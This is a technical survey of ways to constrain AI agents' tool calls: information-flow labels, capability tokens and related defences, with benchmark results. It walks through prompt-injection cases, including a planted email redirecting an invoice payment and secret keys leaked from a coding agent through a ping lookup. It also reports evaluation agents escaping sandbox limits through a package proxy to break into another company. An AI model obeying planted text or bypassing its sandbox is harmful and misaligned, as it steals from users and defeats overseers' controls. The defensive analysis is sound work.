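# Capability tokens, cosigned calls and call-sequence records: ways to constrain AI agents' tool use, compared with information-flow labels

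## How agents use tools and where a call can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through other software. The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, the host, recognises when that text asks to run a function, such as sending an email, querying a database or moving money, and passes the request on. This is useful because the functions work on the user's real accounts, but it is also dangerous because much of the text that steers the model comes from other people. Engineers have tried to limit the danger by labelling data, granting narrow permissions, having both ends of a call sign for it, and checking the recorded order of calls against rules. All of these methods depend on the path a call takes from the model to the tool.

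### The loop

At the start of a turn, the host gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema (a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes). The model replies with a tool call, which contains one tool's name and a value for each argument. The host forwards the call to the tool, which runs and returns a result. The host adds the result to the model's context, the running text the model reads before it writes more. The model then either proposes another call or answers the user.

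Many hosts reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a message format that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Programs called MCP servers provide the tools. The host requests a list of tools from each server and then sends calls to it.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host merges the tools of all its servers into one registry for the model, so tools from one company's mail server and another company's payment server can be available in the same conversation. The July 2026 revision removed sessions, so nothing in the protocol links a call to the one before it, according to the release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The tool's name is now sent in an HTTP header, where a gateway between host and server can read it and reject the call. The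 arguments are sent in the message body, though the server's developer can mark some of them to be copied into headers too.

### An invoice and a planted message

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's 1,200-euro invoice, which is in the user's mailbox. The agent has three tools: `read_email`, `get_balance` and `send_money`. Without an attack, the agent reads the invoice, checks that the account holds enough money, and calls `send_money` with the supplier's account number and the amount.

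Now suppose an attacker writes to the same mailbox to say that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent must pay into a new account, which belongs to the attacker. The agent reads both messages and calls `send_money` with the attacker's account number. It uses the same tools in the same order and sends the same amount as in the honest run, so only the account number differs.

In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as an invoice, and the model follows them. It works because the user's request, the content and the planted instructions all reach the model as one stream of text. Developers train models to give the user's words priority and put markers around outside content, and both measures help. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) objects in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that these measures overlay a distinction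 between instructions and data on a technology that has none. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form, and programmers can stop it by sending commands and data separately. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be".

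Even a clean separation would leave the invoice at risk, because the stranger can drop the instruction and give a false account number for the supplier. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security groups, notes that hostile data can corrupt a tool's arguments even when the model follows no outside instruction.

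### Whose authority moves the money

Planted text would do little harm if the agent had no power to act on it. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model chooses actions and the agent holds credentials that often stay valid for a whole session, so no separate step gives permission for a call the model proposes. Security engineers call this standing or ambient authority. It applies to whatever the holder does, and the holder never has to state which permission it is using or on whose behalf.

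This problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

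Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, but could not specify which authority to use for which file. The problem was hard to patch, because a check for forbidden file names would have needed an update for every new sensitive file, and at one point the rules for opening a file took fourteen logical operators to write down. He proposed using a capability, a single object that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses only that capability to write the debugging output, so knowing the billing file's name doesn't let the user write to it.

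The agent with the invoice is in the same position as the compiler. The user gave it access to the bank account, whoever wrote the email supplied the account number, and the bank receives a well-formed request with valid credentials. The NCSC borrows Hardy's term and describes the problem as exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The same problem can occur on the tool's side. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that a server that uses its own credentials for many callers has to check on every call whether that caller may access the requested object.

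Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of two frameworks for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three limit which tools or operations the model can reach. By default, none has a mandatory check on whether a call's particular values are allowed. A schema can reject a malformed account number, but not an attacker's correctly formatted number used in place of a supplier's. Developers can add the missing check themselves. The audit was done by one independent researcher, covered default settings in specific versions of the code, and included no attack on a live service.

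### A check outside the model

Models differ widely in how often an attacker's message gets them to attempt an unauthorised call. In a comparison of 27 models that Mellafe Zuvic reports, one flagship never attempted the call. The fifteen flagships averaged an attempt rate of about 19%, and the twelve cheaper models, the sort a company might choose for heavy traffic, averaged about 60%. The same model can also behave differently from one run to the next, and an attacker can keep rewording the message until it works. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC advises reducing the risk and the damage, and considering not using a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

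Developers therefore want an enforcement point, which is code outside the model that every tool call must pass through and that can refuse a call. Operating systems have long had such a component, called a reference monitor. The enforcement point must check every call that matters, the agent must be unable to bypass it, and any refusal must come before the tool acts, because logging a payment afterwards does not reverse it. Developers can put the enforcement point inside the host, in a separate proxy on the same machine, or in a gateway in front of the tools. Mellafe Zuvic argues that the location makes no difference to security as long as every call with side effects goes through it.

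*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during internal evaluations. The agents' sandboxes restricted direct connections to the internet, but the agents could reach a shared service for downloading software packages. That service made outside requests on their behalf, which gave them a way around the restriction.

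The same paper describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for human approval before many shell commands but let `ping` run freely. An injected instruction made the agent read secret keys from a file and put them into the address that `ping` looked up, and the lookup sent them to the attacker. The check covered the command but allowed it because the rule ignored what the argument could contain.

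The checking code can also have bugs. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's checker allowed payments of "NaN", a special value meaning "not a number", because a naive comparison with the spending limit did not catch it. The repaired version requires a finite amount within the range and rejects the call on any error.

The rules must also come from a source the model cannot influence. If the model wrote its own list of approved accounts, the message that corrupted the payment could corrupt the list. An enforcement point can correctly enforce a wrong rule, so somebody still has to specify which account is the supplier's. An enforcement point at the tools also does not help when the attacker only wants to change what the agent tells the user, such as which hotel it recommends.

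A host can fall back on asking the user to approve a call. The Model Context Protocol's specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call (its word is "SHOULD"). A confirmation box can count as an enforcement point if the host waits for the user's answer before making the call. It is a weak one in the invoice example, because few people know their supplier's account number well enough to notice a wrong one.

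### Hints and guarantees

MCP also lets a server attach annotations to its tools, but these don't control what a tool does. Four of them are yes-or-no hints about behaviour. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` marks one that may make destructive changes. `idempotentHint` means that repeating the same call is safe, and `openWorldHint` means that the tool deals with outside parties. If a server omits a hint, the protocol defaults to the riskiest value. A host can use the hints to decide when to show a warning or ask for confirmation.

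But the server writes these hints about itself, so a dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files. The specification therefore requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In March 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol wrote that annotations "aren't enforcement." Anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data should get it from network controls or a sandbox. When someone proposes a new annotation, the maintainers suggest asking whether its value depends on it being true. If it does, the proposal needs a contract, which belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. This test applies to several pending proposals, including a draft by GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity labels.

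Even an honest server's hints can't be used to tell a legitimate payment from a stolen one, because both go through the same tool and carry the same hints.

### How researchers measure attacks

Many tests of these defences use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated environment for agents under attack. It has four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. There are 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals across the settings. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases, including 144 from the bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals. One banking task is to pay a bill that the agent finds in a file, and one of the attacker's goals is to get as much money as possible sent to the attacker's account.

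The planted text sits where a stranger could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. After the run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated bank or mailbox to see whether the money moved or the message went out. No language model judges the result, because a good injection might fool it too. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also runs the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests, which shows whether the agent could achieve them at all.

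The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. A defence that refuses every call would score zero, so AgentDojo also reports how many user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran a newer edition of AgentDojo with 949 attacked cases and no added defence, and measured attack success rates of 45.63% for GPT-4o and 33.23% for GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from a single run, and GPT-5.4 had its reasoning switched off.

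These rates hold for particular attack texts, and an attacker who knows the defence may do better. Some papers also count differently, and the 19% and 60% above are attempts by the model, whether or not anything would have stopped them. The rates also depend on the mix of cases. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues cut GPT-4o's rate to 7.5% by having the model choose the tools it needed before it read any outside content. This worked largely because many of the user tasks only required reading, while the attacks required writing. The method fails when the tools for the task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the cases and are in the invoice example. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so a defence that ignores all outside instructions would do worse on them.

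### Four questions about one call

Several of the defences use two cryptographic techniques. One is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and if the function is secure, nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. A record can therefore hold an email's hash instead of the email itself, and anyone who later produces the email can show that it is the same one.

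A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer computes the signature from the message with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check, without contacting the signer, that this private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. The check doesn't test whether the message is true or wise, so an order to pay an attacker can carry a valid signature.

Each of the four mechanisms checks something different about the call to `send_money` with the attacker's account number. Information-flow labels track where that number came from. Capability tokens establish whether the caller has permission to pay this account this amount now. Cosigning checks whether both the caller and the payment tool attest to the call, and a sequence rule checks whether the payment fits the calls that came before it.

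## Information-flow labels, the model the others are measured against

The attacker's account number reached `send_money` from a stranger's email. A host that tracked where the number came from could refuse the payment without judging whether the email looked suspicious, so rewording the email would not help the attacker. Information-flow control is a way to do this tracking. The host labels every piece of data, works out a new label whenever data are combined, and checks the labels before each tool call.

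### Labels and how they combine

A confidentiality label records who may see a piece of data, and an integrity label records how trustworthy its source is. In the simplest scheme, data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. The values are ordered from less to more restrictive, written public ⊑ secret and trusted ⊑ untrusted. Data may flow only to a place whose label is equally or more restrictive, so a secret figure can go into a secret report but not onto a public web page.

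When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the join of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label at least as restrictive as both. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is therefore untrusted, however little of the untrusted one it uses. An ordered set in which every pair has a join is a join-semilattice, which security researchers usually call a lattice. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) trace the approach to Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976).

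A confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers. The join is then the intersection of the lists, because only someone allowed to read both sources may read what is derived from them. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One email, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales and has the readers {Alex, Priya}. Another has the readers {Alex, Marco} and is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the host won't send it to Marco on its own. No attacker is involved here; the labels catch an honest agent's mistake. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the labels would have allowed the reply.

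### Noninterference

The strongest guarantee that labels can aim at is noninterference: changing the secret inputs never changes anything an outsider can see. Write d₁ ~ d₂ when two stores of data agree on everything public, and P(d) for the store that program P leaves behind after running on d. P satisfies noninterference if, for all d₁ and d₂,

d₁ ~ d₂ ⟹ P(d₁) ~ P(d₂)

The integrity version replaces "public" with "trusted". For the invoice, this means that nothing a stranger writes can change which payments the agent makes. The definition compares two runs, so a rule that checks one run at a time cannot express it.

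Agents can rarely meet this standard. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a confidential email about a merger and, if the deal is on, to book a meeting room on a calendar that everyone can see. The booking reveals that the deal is on, even though it contains no text from the email. Researchers call this an implicit flow. To rule out all such flows, the host would have to block every tool with publicly visible effects once the agent had read anything secret.

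Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, consider that too restrictive and settle for a weaker property called explicit secrecy. They write the fixed effect of any particular sequence of steps on the store as a function g. Explicit secrecy requires g(d₁) ~ g(d₂) whenever d₁ ~ d₂. Secret data therefore cannot reach a public place through the steps the agent took, but an observer may still learn something from which steps it took or from their timing.

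### The planner in FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES, which adds taint tracking to a simple planner. The planner is the part of the host that decides what to send to the model and which of the model's calls to carry out. With taint tracking, it also marks everything that secret or untrusted data may have touched.

The planner keeps one label for the whole context. The user's request normally starts it off as trusted and public. Each time a message arrives, the planner makes an update:

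context label ← context label ⊔ label of the new message

The model reads the whole context before it writes, so everything it produces, including its choice of tool and every argument, takes the context label. The host then checks the call against a policy and refuses it if it violates the policy. Otherwise the tool runs, and its result takes the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read. The result enters the context as a new message. In this simple planner, the context label can become more restrictive but never less.

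Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. Under the first, a consequential call such as a payment goes ahead only if the choice of tool and the arguments are trusted. Under the second, a call that sends data out goes ahead only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers. The second policy does not stop prompt injection by itself, since a planted instruction can still trigger a call, but it limits what data the call can reveal. A host can also accept a call that meets either policy, which lets the user deliberately share a document with someone new but still prevents a planted instruction from causing the same disclosure.

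### The invoice with labels

In the invoice example, the labels develop as follows. The readers of an email are its sender and its recipient.

| Message | Its own label | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request to pay | trusted; anyone may read | trusted; anyone may read |
| The supplier's invoice | untrusted; user and supplier | untrusted; user and supplier |
| The stranger's message about a new bank account | untrusted; user and stranger | untrusted; user only |
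| The result of `get_balance` | untrusted; user only | untrusted; user only |

The host lets `get_balance` run in an untrusted context because the call changes nothing. The balance comes from the bank, but it is untrusted because the model had read the stranger's email before making the call. When the model then calls `send_money`, the host refuses the call because it is untrusted and the policy for payments requires a trusted one.

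Even without the stranger's message, the host refuses the honest payment. The supplier's invoice is also an email from outside, so the context is still untrusted when the model calls `send_money`. The planner therefore prevents the theft by refusing to pay any invoice that arrives by email. Costa and colleagues found the same problem in AgentDojo's simulated bank, where many tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file made the context untrusted, which blocked most of the bank's tools.

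### Label explosion

In an ordinary program, an engineer can see which inputs a variable depends on. A language model's next word may depend on anything in its context, and nobody can tell which parts mattered. The only safe assumption is that all of them did, so every output inherits every label, a problem called label explosion. After the agent has read one web page, it can't even send a message that the user dictated word for word.

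Costa and colleagues measured how information-flow labels affect task completion, using GPT-4o on AgentDojo's user tasks without any attack. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, averaged over five runs.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Simple, with labels and policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
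| Full FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The simple planner's results in Travel barely changed because many of the tools there may run in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaks. In the other three settings, the checks reduced the number of tasks the simple planner completed by between half and four-fifths. The full version of FIDES recovers part of that loss by keeping the untrusted text out of the context.

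### Hiding the text from the model that plans

Simon Willison proposed the idea in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern. A planning model receives the user's request and calls the tools. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The host stores tool results in variables, and the planning model passes the variables along by name without reading their contents.

CaMeL, the system presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), follows this pattern strictly. As Girrens and Wang describe it, the planning model turns the user's request into program code and never receives the values the code produces. It therefore cannot change its plan in response to them. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and every tool has its own policy on those records. CaMeL's term for these records is "capabilities", but they are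 labels on data, unlike a capability token, which gives its holder permission to act.

FIDES is more flexible. It hides a result only if the result's label would make the context label more restrictive. The planning model may also open a variable, and the context then takes on that variable's label. Alternatively, the planning model can ask the quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer. Suppose the user asks the agent to look through three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. The planning model asks only for a yes or no, then has the quarantined model put the date and names into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. FIDES records the type of an answer in its label, so a policy can reject an untrusted paragraph but accept an untrusted yes or no, which an attacker can flip but can't use to insert an instruction.

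In the invoice example, the planning model could have the quarantined model extract the account number into a variable, then pass that variable to `send_money`. The decision to pay is now trusted, because it follows from the user's request alone, but the account number is still untrusted. A policy that checks only the decision would allow both the legitimate payment and the theft. A policy that also requires a trusted recipient would block both, unless the number came from a source the user trusts, such as a list of approved payees. AGENTCAP, which is built on capability tokens, also checks where arguments come from.

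This affects how to read Costa and colleagues' results, because they describe the policies in their tests as not checking tool arguments. They counted 152 successful attacks against the simple planner with no policy checks, and none against any planner with checks on. With checks on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring still found three against full FIDES and twenty against the simple planner. They reviewed these by hand and ruled them all out. In some cases the host had blocked the call. In others the attack only changed the wording of a text, or the policy allowed what the attacker wanted, such as a Slack message without a link. That message might still be counted as a successful attack, since the attacker wanted it posted.

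The labels in this test were also better than a real administrator could expect to produce. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack would appear. The zero shows that the enforcement works once the labels are right, but it is weak evidence of how often they would be right in an ordinary company.

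SPA, the 2026 system by Girrens and Wang, does check arguments. Its planning model writes one complete plan before any tool runs, in a small language with six kinds of step. A checker then computes the label of every value in the plan, from source to destination. It permits a tool call only if the tool is allowed to receive data at that level of confidentiality and the inputs are as trustworthy as the tool requires. If the plan branches on data, every step inside the branch inherits that data's label, which covers the implicit flows that FIDES does not cover. If any step fails the check, SPA rejects the plan without trying again or asking the user.

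Girrens and Wang ran SPA with the small model GPT-5.4-nano on 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo. With the label checks off, four attacks succeeded (0.4%), all in the banking tasks, and the agent completed 53.0% of tasks when there was no attack. With the checks on, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed 29.0% of tasks when there was no attack. About 53% of all trials ended because the checker rejected the plan, usually for passing an untrusted result to a tool that required trusted input.

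In those figures, the labels stop four attacks and reduce useful work by 24 percentage points. However, AgentDojo's attacks are mainly planted instructions, and writing the plan in advance already defeats most of those. The labels are meant for attacks that need no instruction, such as supplying a false account number, and this benchmark hardly tests them.

SPA also keeps labels on data that the agent saves for later. In the paper's example, the agent files an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. Without a lasting label, the forged number in the invoice would look like the agent's own notes. On a version of AgentDojo that spreads each task over several requests, the label checks reduced task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. Attack success was 0.3% without the checks and 0.2% with them, and the 0.2% includes two runs in which the checker had already rejected the plan. Girrens and Wang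 acknowledge that their attack only weakly tests this route through saved data.

### Tracing what influenced a call

Label explosion comes from assuming that everything in the context influenced the output. Costa and colleagues point to a method by Siddiqui and others that looks for the messages that did affect a reply, then has the model generate the reply again from those messages alone. The new reply needs only those messages' labels. A host that relaxes labels on this basis relies on the analysis having found every message that affected the reply.

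Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, use a similar idea to audit finished runs. Their tool, NeuroTaint, compares the meaning of a call's arguments with earlier untrusted text, so it can recognise passages the model has paraphrased. If nothing matches, it replaces the suspect text with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have made the call. This catches planted text that changes which tool the agent uses but leaves no words in the arguments.

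Cai and colleagues report that NeuroTaint reached an F1 score of 0.928 on 400 scenarios they built themselves, against 0.522 for a baseline modelled on FIDES. F1 combines the share of real flows found with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect. The comparison is weaker evidence about FIDES than it seems. The baseline works from known paths between tools, and in one of Cai and colleagues' examples it misses a poisoned search result that redirects the agent to an attacker's server. The planner that Costa and colleagues describe would refuse the upload to that server if its policy counted the upload as consequential, because the context was already untrusted. NeuroTaint's strength is distinguishing harmful flows from harmless ones, but it works on finished logs, so it can't stop a payment.

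### Planning around the labels

The planning model in FIDES isn't given the policies, so it may open a variable it doesn't need and have its next call blocked as a result. In one of Costa and colleagues' Slack tasks, the model fetched a list of channels although the user had already named the channel, which unnecessarily lowered the integrity of the context.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, which builds on FIDES to avoid such waste. Prudentia gives the model each tool's policy and the current context label. Before opening a variable, the model is supposed to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. The model can also ask the user to endorse the contents, which changes their label to trusted. For example, if an email lists ten tasks that each need a consequential call,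 the user can endorse its contents once instead of approving ten calls.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that tests of such systems usually make an unfair comparison, because they credit an agent without labels for every task it completes, although many products ask a human before each risky action. So they counted the human approvals each agent would need across the tasks it completed in AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asks before every consequential call needed 48.2 approvals on average, the simple planner with labels needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 and completed 75.7%.

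The results are similar when nobody is available to approve anything. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without approval, FIDES 50.1% and the agent that always asks 24.3%. I think the better case for labels is that they let an agent do more by itself for the same level of protection.

On WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, planted text diverted the unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. It never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. The user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, neither of which requires the agent to read what strangers wrote.

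The claim that no attack on AgentDojo succeeds against Prudentia assumes that the human will spot and reject a malicious call. Endorsement relies on that person even more. In the invoice example, the user would have to endorse an email containing a plausible account number, which is as hard to judge as the confirmation box, and the agent could then act on the whole email without asking again.

### What labels need from everyone else

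*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) classes all eleven of the real attacks on agents it examines as breaches of secure information flow. One is the attack that smuggled secret keys out of Claude Code through `ping`. Labels would handle that case well, because the keys are secret and outsiders can see an address lookup, whatever command performs it. The paper nevertheless calls information-flow control for machine-learning models an open problem.

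Much of the remaining difficulty lies outside the model. Somebody has to decide what is trusted, and one message can need several labels. An email's body is untrusted, for example, but a mail server can authenticate the sender's address, and a timestamp from the system may be safe. Tools also have to preserve labels. A tool that combines a private file with a web page has to return a result with both labels, and a memory store has to return each note with its label. Somebody must also write a policy for every tool. If a source has the wrong label, the host will still apply the policies using that label.

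FIDES and Prudentia both assume that the tools are trustworthy, including the descriptions that the planning model reads. SPA has an optional mode that also hides those descriptions. In this mode, with label checks on, SPA completed only 6.7% of tasks, mostly because it could not match the tools it had generated to the installed ones.

One way to reduce the work is to label tools instead of data. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes SAMOS, a gateway that does this. For each tool, a developer or administrator marks the confidentiality of what it reads and of what it writes as high or low. The gateway keeps a label for the session and updates it after every call.

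Ntousakis tried SAMOS on a known attack against GitHub's MCP server, in which a planted issue in a public repository contained instructions for the agent to copy private information into a public file. After the agent read the public issue, the gateway blocked it from opening a private repository. That rule would also hinder a developer who wants to fix private code in response to a public bug report. SAMOS also has trouble with a tool that can read both kinds of repository, since a single label can't describe it. The developer would have to split the tool in two or have it report a label for each result. The thesis contains only this case study and no benchmark. SAMOS's labels cover only confidentiality, so they would not record that the account number for `send_money` came from a stranger.

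### Where labels are in use

Microsoft and GitHub have gone furthest in putting labels into products, though much of the work is experimental. GitHub's MCP server can label its results if the user turns the feature on. It marks files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private ones as private and trusted. This is a rule of thumb, because a private repository can easily contain text that somebody pasted in from outside.

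GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, has an experimental setting that keeps a context label and checks it before certain calls. According to Microsoft, the setting doesn't yet cover all of the GitHub server's tools and doesn't support other MCP servers. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, also includes variables and a quarantined model. For servers that don't support labels, Microsoft has released an open-source gateway that adds them. An administrator must describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels from arguments to results, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft suggests that a host could save some of this effort by inferring labels from MCP's tool annotations, but those annotations are only hints supplied by the server.

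The label format for GitHub's server is available as a small Go package. The version of 11 May 2026 (pkg.go.dev, *ifc*, 2026) defines trusted and untrusted integrity and a list of confidentiality values, and has a ready-made label for only one tool. A later version on pkg.go.dev adds labels for issues, file contents, commits, notifications and several other kinds of result. The package only describes the labels, which a separate service enforces.

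The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no standard for these labels. Microsoft's prototypes put theirs in a general-purpose metadata field, which other hosts are free to ignore. SEP-1913, a proposal by GitHub and OpenAI, would add common fields for marking data as sensitive, private or from outside, and rules for carrying those marks forward so that a session's sensitivity could rise but never fall. The MCP maintainers listed it as a draft in March 2026, and a list of MCP proposals still did in July 2026.

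## Capability tokens: how permission is issued, narrowed and checked

In the invoice example, information-flow labels blocked both the theft and the legitimate payment, because both account numbers arrived by email. With a capability token, someone decides which payments to allow before the agent opens the mailbox. If the user's company issues a token for paying the supplier's known account, the bank can refuse payments to any other account without knowing where the account number came from.

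### Access lists and capabilities

Security engineers picture permissions as a grid, with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, account or other resource. Each cell lists what that user may do with that resource. Many systems store the grid by column, so each resource has an access list of the users who may use it. When a request arrives, the system identifies the sender and looks for them on the list. A capability is a single cell that the user holds. It identifies the resource and grants the right to use it, so the system only has to check that the capability is genuine and covers the request.

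Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, credits the idea of capabilities to Dennis and Van Horn's *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), which introduced them as unforgeable tokens of authority. Inside one computer, the operating system can prevent programs from forging capabilities. A token that travels between companies needs a cryptographic tag or signature instead.

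With an access list, the name of a resource and the permission to use it can come from different people, as they did for Hardy's compiler and for the agent with the invoice. A capability for paying the supplier's account can't be used to pay any other account.

### API keys, OAuth scopes and identity credentials

An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) classes API keys and ordinary OAuth tokens as pure bearer tokens, which give unconditional authority to whoever presents them.

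OAuth is the usual way for a user to let one application act on an account held with another. An authorisation server issues the application a token with a scope, a short label such as `payments` for a class of actions. An ordinary scope doesn't specify the supplier's account or the amount. The Rich Authorization Requests extension can add such details, but it gives the holder no way to make a narrower token for a helper. Another extension, Token Exchange, lets the holder ask the authorisation server for a narrower token, so every handover depends on that server being available.

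An identity credential proves who its holder is, but the tool must still determine what that holder is allowed to do. For example, a bank can be certain that a request comes from the user's own agent and still send the user's money to an attacker.

### Macaroons

Macaroons are tokens whose permissions a holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. They use HMAC, a method that uses a hash function to compute a short tag from a message and a secret key. Only someone who has the key can feasibly compute or check the tag, and the tag doesn't reveal the key.

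Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a storage service that keeps data in numbered chunks. The service has a secret root key K. To give a customer full access, it picks a random identifier and computes the first tag:

t₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

The macaroon consists of the identifier and t₀. A holder who wants to restrict it adds a caveat, which is a condition that every request must meet, and uses the old tag as the key for the new one:

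t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "chunk ∈ {100..500}")

t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "operation = read")

The narrowed macaroon contains the identifier, the two caveats and t₂, but not t₀ or t₁. When someone presents it, the service starts from K, recomputes the three tags in order and compares the last one with the tag it received. It then tests the request against every caveat and refuses the request if any fails.

Whoever receives this macaroon can add a third caveat, because t₂ is all they need to compute t₃. To remove the second caveat, they would need t₁, and they can't recover that key from t₂. If they change a caveat's wording, the tags no longer match and the check fails. Adding a looser caveat, such as one that allows chunks 1 to 1,000, has no effect because the earlier limit still applies. Whoever narrowed the macaroon may keep a copy of t₀, and with it full access, so the caveats restrict only the recipient.

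The weakness of macaroons is that checking one requires the root key to recompute t₀, and anyone who has that key can create a macaroon for anything. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, makes this objection. The problem matters little if the bank issues and checks the macaroons itself. But a gateway that checks calls for several companies would need all their root keys, or have to ask the companies about every call.

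A caveat can also require the holder to obtain a fresh proof from a third party and send it with the request. Birgisson and colleagues describe a photo owner who shares a link that works only for members of a group at an unrelated service. A bank could use the same kind of caveat to require a manager's approval for a payment.

*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines security for macaroon schemes. Macaroons still have no official standard. Neil Madden (2024), who describes himself as a big fan of macaroons, lists this among the reasons not to use them.

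### Biscuit and public keys

Biscuit is a token format that keeps the macaroon's method of adding restrictions but replaces the shared secret with digital signatures. According to Biscuit's documentation, any application that has the issuer's public key can verify a token. The public key cannot be used to forge one, so a gateway can check tokens from many companies without holding their secrets.

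A Biscuit is a list of blocks. The issuer writes the first block, which sets out the rights, and creates a throwaway pair of keys. It signs the block together with the throwaway public key, and puts the throwaway private key in the token. A holder who wants to add a restriction does the same one step further on:

- The issuer's private key signs block 0 and public key 1.
- Private key 1 signs block 1 and public key 2.
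- The token now carries private key 2.

The holder is meant to destroy private key 1 after using it. A recipient who wanted to remove block 1 would need that key to continue from block 0, just as the recipient of a macaroon would need the missing tag. A holder can also seal the token by replacing the last private key with a signature made with it, so that nobody can add another block.

Biscuit uses a version of Datalog, a logic language of facts and rules, for its conditions. A company can therefore write conditions more complicated than a list of permitted values, but the enforcement point has to run a small logic engine on rules that may come from an untrusted holder.

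### Stolen tokens and proof of possession

Biscuit is a bearer token, so anyone with a copy can use it. Agents leave copies in many places, and Niyikiza mentions the model's context, tool results and messages between agents. If a planted instruction gets the agent to print its token on a web page, the attacker can use the token until it expires.

Proof of possession makes a copied token useless without the holder's private key. The issuer puts the holder's public key in the token, and the holder signs each call with the matching private key. The enforcement point checks that signature against the public key. This works only if the private key stays out of the places the token might leak from, so the host should do the signing and never expose the key to the model.

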